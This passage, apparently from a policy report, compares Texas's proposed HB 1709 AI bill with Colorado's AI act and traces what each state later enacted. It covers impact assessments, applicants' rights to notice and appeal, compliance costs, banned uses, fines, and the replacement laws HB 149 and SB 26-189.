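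Neither list requires the retailer to test the tool for bias. The retailer must report "any metrics" it used, but if it never compared the selection rates of men and women, it has none to report. Fisher Phillips' *Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation* said employers would have to conduct "regular bias audits", but the bill contains no such requirement. A retailer that did no testing would still have needed to analyze foreseeable risks. The attorney general could have argued that reasonable care required testing, but the presumption would have favored the retailer.

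Colorado's law comes closer to requiring a test, because deployers must review each high-risk system at least once a year to make sure that it is not causing algorithmic discrimination. The October draft of the Texas bill had the same rule, but Capriglione removed it before filing. He also removed a requirement to assign human oversight of consequential decisions to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

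| Deployer's duty | October draft | HB 1709 | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Twice a year | Yearly | Yearly |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Within 90 days | Within 90 days | Within 90 days |
| Separate yearly review for discrimination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human oversight of decisions | Yes | No | No, but human review on appeal where feasible |
| Report of discrimination | Within 10 days | "As soon as practicable" | Within 90 days |
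| Public statement on website | No | No | Yes |

K&L Gates's alert on the filed bill listed the draft's schedule for impact assessments, human oversight, yearly review and ten-day reports. An employer who relied on the alert would have expected a much more demanding bill than the one Capriglione filed.

### Companies that build their own systems

If the retailer built the résumé tool itself, section 551.006(h) seems to exempt it from the impact assessment. A developer that is also a deployer "is not required to generate and store an impact assessment" unless an unaffiliated deployer receives the system. Colorado's similar sentence waives only "the documentation required by this section", which is the section on developers. That waiver is sensible because a Colorado retailer using its own tool has nobody to send developer documentation to, but the retailer must still write an impact assessment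 as a deployer.

The Texas version has the opposite effect. A bank or retailer that built its own system could have scored millions of people without writing an impact assessment, while a competitor that bought its system would have had to write one every year. The sentence was already in the October draft. It looks like a mistake in adapting Colorado's law, because Texas did not need Colorado's waiver. The High-Risk Report is due only when a developer supplies a system to a deployer. The drafters may have moved the sentence to the section on impact assessments and changed the document's name to match. They could also have meant it as a concession to large companies, and the text alone is not enough to tell.

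The exemption is stranger when combined with the rule that turns some deployers into developers. The retailer that has its email chatbot rank applicants is both a developer and a deployer, and it supplies the system to nobody else. Read literally, the bill would not require it to do an impact assessment, even though it is using a product not designed for hiring. It would still have to take reasonable care toward applicants, assess the risk of discrimination before deployment, and adopt a risk policy.

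### Risk policies and reports of discrimination

HB 1709 requires a risk-management policy from both developers and deployers, while Colorado requires one only from deployers. Each policy must describe how the company identifies, documents and reduces the risk of discrimination, and be reasonable for the company's size and the system's use. The Texas policy must also address the uses the bill bans. Colorado's must name the responsible personnel, and the deployer must review and update it regularly over the life of the system. HB 1709 has no rule on updates to the policy, although Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that all the bill's compliance documents "must be updated regularly".

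The Texas bill again refers companies to NIST's profile for generative AI. Colorado accepts NIST's general AI risk framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or any recognized framework at least as strict as the act. Colorado's list is better suited to a résumé scorer and to a company that operates in several countries.

Colorado requires developers and deployers to publish a statement on their high-risk systems and how they manage the risk of discrimination. Deployers' statements must also detail what information they collect and where it comes from. HB 1709 requires no public statement from either group. Ball wrote of the October draft that deployers would write their reports "mostly to themselves", and this is also true of the filed bill. He was complaining about pointless paperwork, but the problem would trouble a supporter of regulation at least as much, since a journalist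 or a rejected applicant could not have found out which companies used such tools.

HB 1709's rule on discovered discrimination is stronger than Colorado's in one way. A deployer that learns its system has caused algorithmic discrimination must notify the people affected, as well as the state's new AI council, the attorney general or its industry's regulator. Colorado requires notice only to the attorney general. In the October draft, the duty also covered discrimination that was only likely and any "inappropriate" decision, but the draft didn't define "inappropriate".

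Both states may have overestimated how many reports they would receive. Algorithmic discrimination is by definition unlawful, so a company that reports it admits breaking the law. Its lawyers would probably advise it to describe unequal results as a disparity under review, which neither text requires it to report.

### What the applicant would have learned

Suppose the tool misreads a date on a résumé, records a five-year gap in employment, and gives the applicant a score of 41. In Colorado, the retailer must tell the applicant before the decision that it uses a high-risk system, and must plainly describe the system, its purpose and the nature of the decision. After the rejection, it must give the principal reasons, including how the score contributed, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. The applicant can then correct the date and appeal. A human must review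 the appeal if that is technically feasible. The retailer need not offer an appeal if doing so is not in the applicant's interest, for example because delay could endanger someone's life.

In Texas, the same applicant might have learned nothing. Section 551.007 requires disclosures only for a high-risk system "intended to interact with consumers", and a tool that reads résumés in the background does not interact with anyone. If the retailer used a chatbot to interview applicants instead, it would have to disclose eight things:

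- that the applicant is dealing with AI
- the system's purpose
- that the system may or will make a consequential decision
- the nature of that decision
- the factors in the decision
- the deployer's contact information
- which parts of the process are human, which are automated, and how they inform the decision
- the applicant's rights to an appeal and an explanation

The bill requires more disclosure in advance than Colorado does, particularly about the factors. It requires these disclosures even when the interviewer is obviously a machine. Colorado separately requires companies to identify any AI system that interacts with consumers, high-risk or not, unless it is obvious that the system is AI.

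Section 551.108 gives Texans a right to appeal and to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right to appeal covers decisions that adversely affect "health, safety, or fundamental rights", a phrase from Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. European law protects the freedom to choose an occupation as a fundamental right, but American constitutional law does not normally treat a job with a private employer that way. The retailer could therefore have argued that a rejected applicant had no appeal. The applicant's best reply would have been that freedom from unlawful discrimination is a fundamental right, but that would not have helped someone rejected because the system misread a date.

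The October draft was more generous, allowing an appeal from any consequential decision made by a high-risk system, with or without human oversight. The filed bill omits the words about oversight, which leaves room to argue that a decision is not "made by" the system if a manager approves it. The bill also sets no deadline for appeals, does not require a human to hear them, and gives no right to correct data. The applicant with the misread date might never have known they could appeal, because the bill requires notice of these rights only in the disclosures for systems that interact with consumers.

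Fisher Phillips pointed out that employers would not have had to accommodate applicants who wanted to opt out of AI decisions under HB 1709. Colorado's act does not create a right to opt out either. It only requires deployers to mention the right to opt out of profiling under the state's privacy law, where that right applies.

### Whether model updates meant constant rewriting

Ball's best-known objection to these duties is that developers modify the most advanced language models "almost monthly", so they and their customers would be rewriting compliance documents "constantly". Both the October draft and the filed bill define substantial modification, though Ball wrote in an earlier essay that the draft did not define what counts as an update.

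The filed bill counts only a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". An update that makes a chatbot faster or better at arithmetic would not normally qualify. Under the October draft and the Colorado act, the change must create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk. An update that worsens an existing bias against older applicants clearly counts under the filed bill, but a Colorado company could argue that the risk is not new. Colorado also excludes changes that a system makes by continuing to learn after release, provided the deployer planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation includes them. HB 1709 has no such exclusion, but these changes may not be "deliberate" anyway.

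An employer could have met every deadline with four assessments a year, even if the vendor updated its model on the first of every month and every update increased the risk. An assessment completed in late March, for example, would have fallen within ninety days of the January, February and March updates.

Ball's objection is stronger for developers. They have only thirty days after a modification to give deployers the necessary information, so a developer that updates its system monthly could have to do this every month. Section 551.003(c) also applies when someone "intentionally or substantially" modifies a system, but the defined term is "intentional *and* substantial modification". Read literally, the "or" covers every deliberate update, however harmless. A court would probably have applied the definition anyway, but a cautious developer might not have relied on that.

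Ball did not mention that the definition would also have required someone to check each update, since a company cannot know whether an update increases the risk of discrimination without examining it. For a general-purpose model with thousands of business customers, it is hard to say who would do this, because the developer cannot see each customer's use and the customer may not know exactly what changed.

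### The dispute over compliance cost

Opponents of the bill mostly asserted that compliance would be expensive without estimating the cost. The best-known statement, R Street Institute's letter to legislators *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, warned of "burdensome compliance costs" but gave no figures, and recommended Utah's lighter law. Its signers came from free-market policy groups, including Americans for Tax Reform, not from companies that would have had to comply. The letter addressed the October draft and said the burden would fall particularly on small businesses, which that draft already exempted.

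Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* discusses HB 1709, using a résumé-ranking tool as its example. It claims that the bill could reach any AI tool in the covered fields, however little the tool influences decisions, but the filed definition of a substantial factor rules that out. It also criticizes a right to sue that Capriglione had already removed. Its argument about medium-sized companies is better. An impact assessment takes about the same work whether a tool screens five hundred applicants or five hundred thousand, so a company that had just outgrown the small-business exemption would have paid more per applicant than a much larger one.

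Ball listed seven uses of AI in a single hire and argued that the employer would need an impact assessment for each: writing the job description, advertising the job, blocking bots, filtering applications, scheduling interviews, extracting information from résumés, and setting the salary. Filtering would certainly have needed one if it eliminated people, and a system that determined the salary probably would have too. But it is hard to see how an interview scheduler could weigh more than any other factor in whether someone gets a job. Advertising is a closer case, since an algorithm that never shows the advertisement to older people may be the only reason they do not apply. The platform that runs the algorithm, rather than the employer, might then be the deployer.

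In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) cited an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that complying with the European law would normally cost a company 5 to 15 percent of its spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. Ball applied the estimate to HB 1709 and about a dozen similar state bills, but noted that it predated ChatGPT and might be too low for general-purpose models. It may well be too high for Texas, however. Matt Scherer, who wanted a tougher bill, told Meyer that HB 1709 was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the European law.

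The main defense of the bill on cost came from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of AI training data. Its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025), which addressed the filed bill rather than the October draft, argued that record-keeping is a normal part of any business and that developers and deployers "already keep logs of the information required". It offered no evidence for the second claim, which is more plausible for training data and performance results than for an analysis of discrimination risks. Companies that already had such an analysis could have complied cheaply, but the bill was meant to change the practices of those that did not.

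The coalition also argued that similar wording across states would help companies comply with every state's law. The impact assessment supports this argument, since a retailer that had written one for Colorado would have had seven of the eight parts ready, and Texas might have accepted the whole document unchanged. The Texas assessment might therefore have added little cost for a national company. A Texas company with no business in Colorado would have had to write the whole assessment.

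## Banned uses, penalties, and why neither state's scheme was enforced

Subchapter B of HB 1709 bans six uses of AI outright. The bans apply to any AI system, not only high-risk ones, and a company that took reasonable care could still violate them. SB 24-205 has no such list. Most of the Texas bans follow Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, sometimes almost word for word, but they tend to leave out the conditions that keep the European bans narrow.

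### The six prohibitions

| Banned use | HB 1709 | Article 5 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (551.051) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to decide and are likely to cause significant harm | Nearly identical |
| Social scoring (551.052) | Classifying people by behavior or personal characteristics in order to give them a social score | Only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
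| Biometric identification (551.053) | Identifying particular people with a system built from biometric identifiers and images gathered from public sources | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping; separate limits on live identification by police |
| Inferring sensitive traits (551.054) | Inferring race, political opinions, beliefs, "ethnic orientation", mental health diagnosis or sex from biometric identifiers | Similar, but with union membership and sexual orientation instead of mental health and sex |
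| Exploiting personal attributes (551.055) | Using race, sex, religion, age, disability, poverty and so on to distort behavior in a way likely to cause harm | Only age, disability, and social or economic situation, and only significant harm |
| Sexual imagery (551.056) | Child sexual abuse material, and sexual deepfakes that violate the Texas Penal Code | No equivalent in the act as adopted in 2024 |

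The conditions missing from HB 1709 matter most for social scoring. A ride-hailing company might use AI to rate passengers by how they treat drivers and refuse rides to the rudest. Article 5 of the EU AI Act would probably allow this, because the consequence is mild and relates to the behavior. HB 1709 requires no bad consequence, only an intent to produce "a social score or similar categorical estimation or valuation", which describes the passenger rating fairly well.

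The ban on inferring sensitive traits has no exception for medicine. A voiceprint counts as a biometric identifier, so a tool that diagnoses depression from a patient's voiceprint could have been illegal even if the patient's own doctor used it with consent. Capriglione's October draft did not have this problem because its list of sensitive traits left out mental health.

The October draft also banned exploiting personal attributes only where "significant harm" was likely, as European law does. The filed bill dropped the word "significant", so a betting app that used AI to find people short of money and push them into betting might have violated the ban even if each of them lost only $20.

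Before filing, Capriglione removed a seventh ban from the draft, on any system capable of inferring a person's emotions without that person's express consent. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. He was right to drop the ban, because it would have covered any chatbot that can tell when the writer of an email is angry.

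### Systems "capable of producing" illegal images

In the October draft, the bans on biometric capture and on inferring sensitive traits also covered systems that were only capable of doing these things. Capriglione removed the capability wording from both bans but kept it in the ban on sexual imagery. The filed bill bans any system that "is capable of producing" the illegal material, even if it has never done so and regardless of what its developer intended.

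Read literally, this ban covers most general-purpose image generators, because a model that can draw nude adults and a particular person's face can usually combine the two. Developers add filters, but users find ways around them. A developer could argue that a well-filtered system is not "capable" of producing such images. A court might have agreed, since the alternative was to outlaw a whole class of products under a bill meant to promote AI in Texas. But the bill has no standard for how effective the filters must be.

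There is a reasonable case for regulating capability, because a ban that applies only once an image exists comes too late for the person in it, and the developer is best placed to prevent the image. But the clause would have missed many of the most likely offenders. The small-business exemption would have excluded a five-person company selling an app that undresses people in photographs. A developer that met the conditions for open-source systems would also have been exempt. The criminal law would still have applied to people who made the images.

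### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose the attorney general receives complaints that the retailer's résumé tool is unfair to women. With reasonable cause to suspect a violation, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The attorney general may use it to request the retailer's risk policy and impact assessments. (The October draft mentioned only the risk policy.) Before suing, the attorney general must give the retailer at least 30 days' written notice of the provisions it has allegedly violated.

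The retailer can stop the case by curing the violation within those 30 days. It must send the attorney general a written statement that it has done so, with supporting documents. It must also notify the state's AI Council and, if feasible, the affected consumer, and change its internal policies if necessary. It can be fined if it misses the deadline or breaks the promises in its statement.

| Violation | October draft | HB 1709 |
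|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation, not cured | $5,000–10,000 each | $50,000–100,000 each |
| Banned use not cured, or violation that cannot be cured | $40,000–100,000 each | $80,000–200,000 each |
| Continuing to operate in violation | $1,000–20,000 a day | $2,000–40,000 a day |

Between the draft and the filed bill, Capriglione raised the fines for ordinary violations tenfold but only doubled those for banned uses. The minimum fine for a banned use was eight times the minimum for an ordinary violation in the draft, but only 1.6 times in the filed bill. A retailer that did not complete its impact assessment could therefore have paid more than a company that ran a social-scoring system.

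Some violations are hard to cure. Even if the retailer replaces its tool, it cannot give last year's applicants the interviews they missed. The higher range seems to apply to any violation "determined to be uncurable", but the bill does not specify who determines this.

The bill's definitions also undermine its fines for banned uses. Only developers and deployers can be fined, and a company is a deployer only if it uses a high-risk system, a category that excludes banned systems. Read literally, a company that bought an illegal social-scoring system and used no other AI would not be a deployer, so the attorney general could get an injunction against it but no fine. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because the section on fines was plainly written on the assumption that banned uses can lead to them. Distributors are entitled to notice but cannot be fined, and curing a violation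 would not protect them from a lawsuit.

The filed bill would also have let state agencies suspend or revoke the licenses of people they regulate, such as doctors, and fine them up to $100,000 for a banned use.

Capriglione's October draft would have let consumers sue over banned uses, though only for court orders and legal costs, not damages. The filed bill dropped that right. The draft's clause follows House Bill 20, the state's 2021 law on social-media moderation, almost word for word. It would have let consumers sue even after another court had declared the AI law unconstitutional, unless that ruling bound the court hearing their case.

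### Colorado's penalties and defenses

Colorado's SB 24-205 set no penalty of its own. It made a violation an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which generally allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer or transaction separately. If the retailer's tool unlawfully rejected 300 women, the Colorado maximum would be $6 million, but there is no minimum, so a judge could have imposed very little. HB 1709 has no rule for counting violations. The Texas fine for failing to cure would be $50,000 to $100,000 if the faulty tool counts as one violation, but $15 million to $30 million if each rejection does.

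Colorado's 2024 act gives a company an affirmative defense if it finds and fixes its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise follows a recognized risk framework such as NIST's. The company must prove all of this, and the act has no period for curing violations after a notice. HB 1709 would have let a Texas company ignore a problem until the attorney general wrote to it, then escape punishment by fixing it within 30 days, and the bill does not limit how often a company could do so. Colorado's defense is better for finding discrimination because it gives companies a reason to look for it. The Texas cure period is more lenient toward a company that has honestly misread the law, which would have been easy to do with HB 1709.

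Colorado gives its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce its AI act and expressly rules out private lawsuits under it. HB 1709 does neither, although Texas courts seldom infer a right to sue that the legislature has not granted. Colorado's attorney general can also demand a company's documents without first suspecting a violation, and can adopt rules on what the company's notices, risk policies and impact assessments must contain. HB 1709 gives the Texas attorney general no power to make rules.

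### The AI Council and the sandbox

HB 1709 would have given rulemaking power to the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. The Council would have had eight voting members from the public, four chosen by the governor and two each by the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House, plus a senator and a representative without votes. In a post that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, Dean Ball called the Council "the most powerful AI regulator in America". He pointed to section 553.102, which would have let it adopt rules including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment".

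Those words are broad, but the same section allows only rules "necessary to administer its duties under this chapter". The duties in section 553.001 are mostly advisory. The Council would recommend changes to criminal and product-liability law, identify regulations that hold back innovation, and advise state agencies. It would also investigate whether technology companies had captured their regulators or were censoring users, though the bill gives it no power to compel evidence. Section 553.101 limits the Council's advisory opinions to the state's own use of AI.

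Breaking a Council rule would have carried no fine. The Texas attorney general's powers cover violations of Chapter 551, while the Council's rules come under Chapter 553, which contains no penalties. Colorado's attorney general, who could write rules for high-risk systems and sue companies that broke them, had more power over AI than the Council would have had. So did California's privacy agency, which can write binding rules and fine companies.

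Ball's claim is therefore wrong, but he had some reason to worry. An ambitious Council could have published ethical standards for private companies, and a court might have consulted them when deciding what reasonable care required. The October draft supported his claim better, because it made the Council responsible for ensuring that AI development in Texas was safe and ethical, without limiting how it could do so. HB 149 later explicitly prohibited the Council from making binding rules, according to the National Law Review.

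Under the bill, the state's Department of Information Resources would run the sandbox, and companies would apply to the Council to join. Applicants would have to describe their system, assess its risks, plan how to reduce any harm, and prove that they complied with federal AI law. Participants would have to report every quarter, and the six bans would still apply to them. The department could extend the 36-month limit for good cause.

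The sandbox would probably have offered participants little. Its chapter covers deployment as well as testing, and the quarterly reports must include feedback from consumers. But the exemption in Chapter 551 applies only to systems used "exclusively" for research, testing and other work before deployment. Participants whose products already had customers would not have qualified, and the rest had little need of the exemption because the attorney general could not seek civil penalties over systems isolated from customers.

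### What Texas passed instead

HB 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups", according to the Transparency Coalition's article *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The House passed the replacement bill, HB 149, 146 to 3 on 23 April 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

HB 149 dropped impact assessments for private companies, as MultiState reported, along with the other duties for high-risk systems. Its remaining rule on discrimination bans developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). If the résumé tool rejects far more women than men but the retailer did not intend this, the retailer has not violated HB 149. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

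The other bans narrowed in similar ways. The ban on illegal sexual images now covers only systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing them, which excludes ordinary image generators. The ban on biometric identification applies only to government bodies, whereas HB 1709 mainly targeted businesses.

HB 149 gives companies 60 days to cure a violation. It sets fines of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. It also gives a defense to companies that find violations through their own testing or internal review. That defense is closer to Colorado's 2024 act than anything in HB 1709's enforcement provisions is.

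In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione said that Colorado's law tries to regulate high-risk uses, while the Texas law, HB 149, aims to prevent and respond to harm from the misuse of AI. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he added. This is a fair description of HB 149, but six months earlier he had filed HB 1709, which would have regulated high-risk uses in much the same way as Colorado's law.

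He also made HB 149 sound tougher than it is. He told IAPP that an insurer could be liable for each denial if its AI tool wrongfully denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners. At the rates for uncurable violations, those penalties would total at least $400 million. But a tool's mistakes do not show an intent to discriminate, and the ban exempts insurers already subject to state law on unfair discrimination in insurance.

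The main cuts to the bill were much more likely a response to opposition from business and free-market groups than to pressure from Congress. That opposition began with the October draft, and HB 149 removed most of what the groups had objected to. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that legislators may have scaled the bill back to placate Congress, which was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This may help explain late amendments, but it cannot explain the main cuts, since Capriglione said he had filed the bill and done most of the work before the moratorium was proposed.

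### Delay and replacement in Colorado

Colorado's legislators tried to revise SB 24-205 in 2025 but could not agree, so they only delayed companies' duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Rice, *SB 189*, 2026). Governor Polis then convened a working group, which published proposals for a lighter law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the act, and the US Justice Department also challenged it. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Robert Rodriguez was again the lead sponsor, joined by several Republican senators, though none had joined him in 2024.

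Under section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the repeal of the old provisions takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may have formally applied for the second half of 2026. The lawsuit seems to have made this harmless. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement had been suspended since xAI sued. Mills wrote as though the suspension applied to the new law, but xAI had challenged the old one.

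SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments, risk policies, public statements and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It keeps most of the rights the 2024 act gave individuals. The applicant whose résumé the tool misread must still receive notice that the retailer uses such a tool and, within 30 days of the rejection, a plain description of the part it played. The applicant can have the wrong date corrected, but not the score, and can ask for a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision, which the retailer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

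The new law covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It would cover the bank that gave its AI score a weight of 30%, although HB 1709 probably would not have. The law also states that job applicants and employees are consumers, which HB 1709 left unclear. In cases involving these tools under the state's existing discrimination laws, it requires fault to be divided between developer and deployer, and it generally voids contracts that shift one company's liability to the other.

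Colorado's attorney general remains the only enforcer. Until 2030, companies will normally have 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but those that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period. The cure period resembles the one in Texas, which had adopted a defense like Colorado's a year earlier. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, so there will probably be few investigations.

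Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before the law takes effect. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft sets standards for when AI materially influences a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review (Byte Back, 2026). The office issued a revised version on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules, while business groups complained about the short time to comply.

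In a cover letter to the revised draft, the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Crenshaw is right, but the 60-day cure period already protects most companies that make an honest mistake. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027 and described the 2024 act as "never implemented".
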